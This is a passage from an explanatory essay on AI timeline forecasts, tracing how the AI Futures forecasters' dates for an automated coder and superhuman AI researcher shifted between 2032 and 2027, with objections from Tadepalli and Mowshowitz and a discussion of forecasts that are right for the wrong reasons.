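The forecasters also revised their model of progress after full automation. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of uplift took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, with improvements in research taste alone, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months at a ratio of 0.7 and 45 months at 1.2. The ratio depends on how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than a typical researcher's, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective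 compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. All three are uncertain, and the doublings still got shorter in 38% of simulations.

The shape of the time-horizon trend mattered just as much. With Kokotajlo's settings, the automated coder was forecast for 2029 if doubling times kept getting shorter and for 2034 if they stayed constant. With a constant doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent trend, the forecast was 2030.

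Both forecasters adjusted the model's output. Kokotajlo added a year for caution. Lifland moved the median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because an earlier decision to allow for unknown mistakes in the AI 2027 model had turned out well.

### From 2032 to 2027 in eleven months

The forecasts soon moved back to earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

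By August the group had added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift. In a simple version of the second, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder required an uplift of 20x. On those estimates, the excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. This method has the advantage that an uplift of 20x has a clearer meaning than a time horizon of one year.

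In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast a superhuman AI researcher, which they now define as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
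| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

They expected this milestone in 2027 and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The similar dates are also weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be, because most of the methods rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's figures.

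The February 2027 date needs the most caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of the 1.7x speed-up that METR's estimate implies for November, so keeping only the simulations that match it discards almost all of them. In a typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If the model lacks the true cause of the acceleration, the remaining simulations may reproduce the right speed for the wrong reason. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later. They have possible explanations for the model's failure but no strong conclusion, so they have revised the date without knowing which assumption was wrong.

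### Objections to the 2027 date

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that the forecasters may have missed faster growth in experimental compute as a cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. Using Greenblatt's formula for research pace, Tadepalli calculates that if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in uplift. A company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to give them more chips. In that case AI would still be an indirect cause of the acceleration, but the effect would last only while the company could keep finding chips.

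Tadepalli also doubts the uplift figures. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported uplift had reached 12x by October 2026. Even 7x would imply, by the same formula, that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep using frontier AI. With the exponents in Greenblatt's formula, the answer implies an uplift of

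(1 / 0.7)^(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 1.3

This is a better question than asking people for a multiple, because it makes them think about what they would give up. But OpenAI asked them to compare frontier AI with GPT-5.2, not with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.4 times as productive, the total is about 1.9x, which is still far below 7x.

Tadepalli also objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Someone who thinks progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields therefore has no reason to change their mind. This objection seems right, and it weakens the forecast of AI that beats experts in all fields much more than the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

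Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This more cautious reading of much the same evidence is reasonable, given the unexplained failure of the forecasters' own model.

### Right dates from wrong inputs

The model behind *AI 2027* handled diminishing returns badly, left out compute for experiments and contained a bug. Correcting these flaws and other settings moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher five years later. If one does arrive in 2027, the original forecast will look remarkably accurate, but only because some error in the opposite direction cancelled out the others.

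For example, a forecaster might think AGI needs a million times today's effective compute, which grows 10x a year, and so predict it in six years. If AGI actually needs only a thousand times as much, but effective compute grows 3.2x a year, it still arrives in six years, so the date is right even though both inputs are badly wrong. If researchers then find a method that saves a factor of ten, the forecaster expects AGI one year sooner, but it comes two years sooner. Measuring the growth of effective compute would have revealed the mistake within a year.

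Older forecasts based on the brain deserve the same suspicion. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s by comparing computers with the brain. In 1988, Hans Moravec had used the same method to predict AGI by 2010, but in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes this record as surprisingly good. These forecasts do compare well with what most people expected at the time, but the same method produced dates 30 years apart, and Cotra's much more careful version gave 2050.

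The newest forecasts also contain inputs that can be checked before the final date. Kokotajlo's August estimates imply a coding uplift of about 3x in January 2027 and 5x in June. If controlled trials or questions about trade-offs find roughly those values, that part of the forecast is on track, even if the final date turns out to be wrong. If uplift is still near 2x in June and a superhuman AI researcher arrives by December anyway, the forecasters will have been right about the year because of a jump that their trend did not predict.
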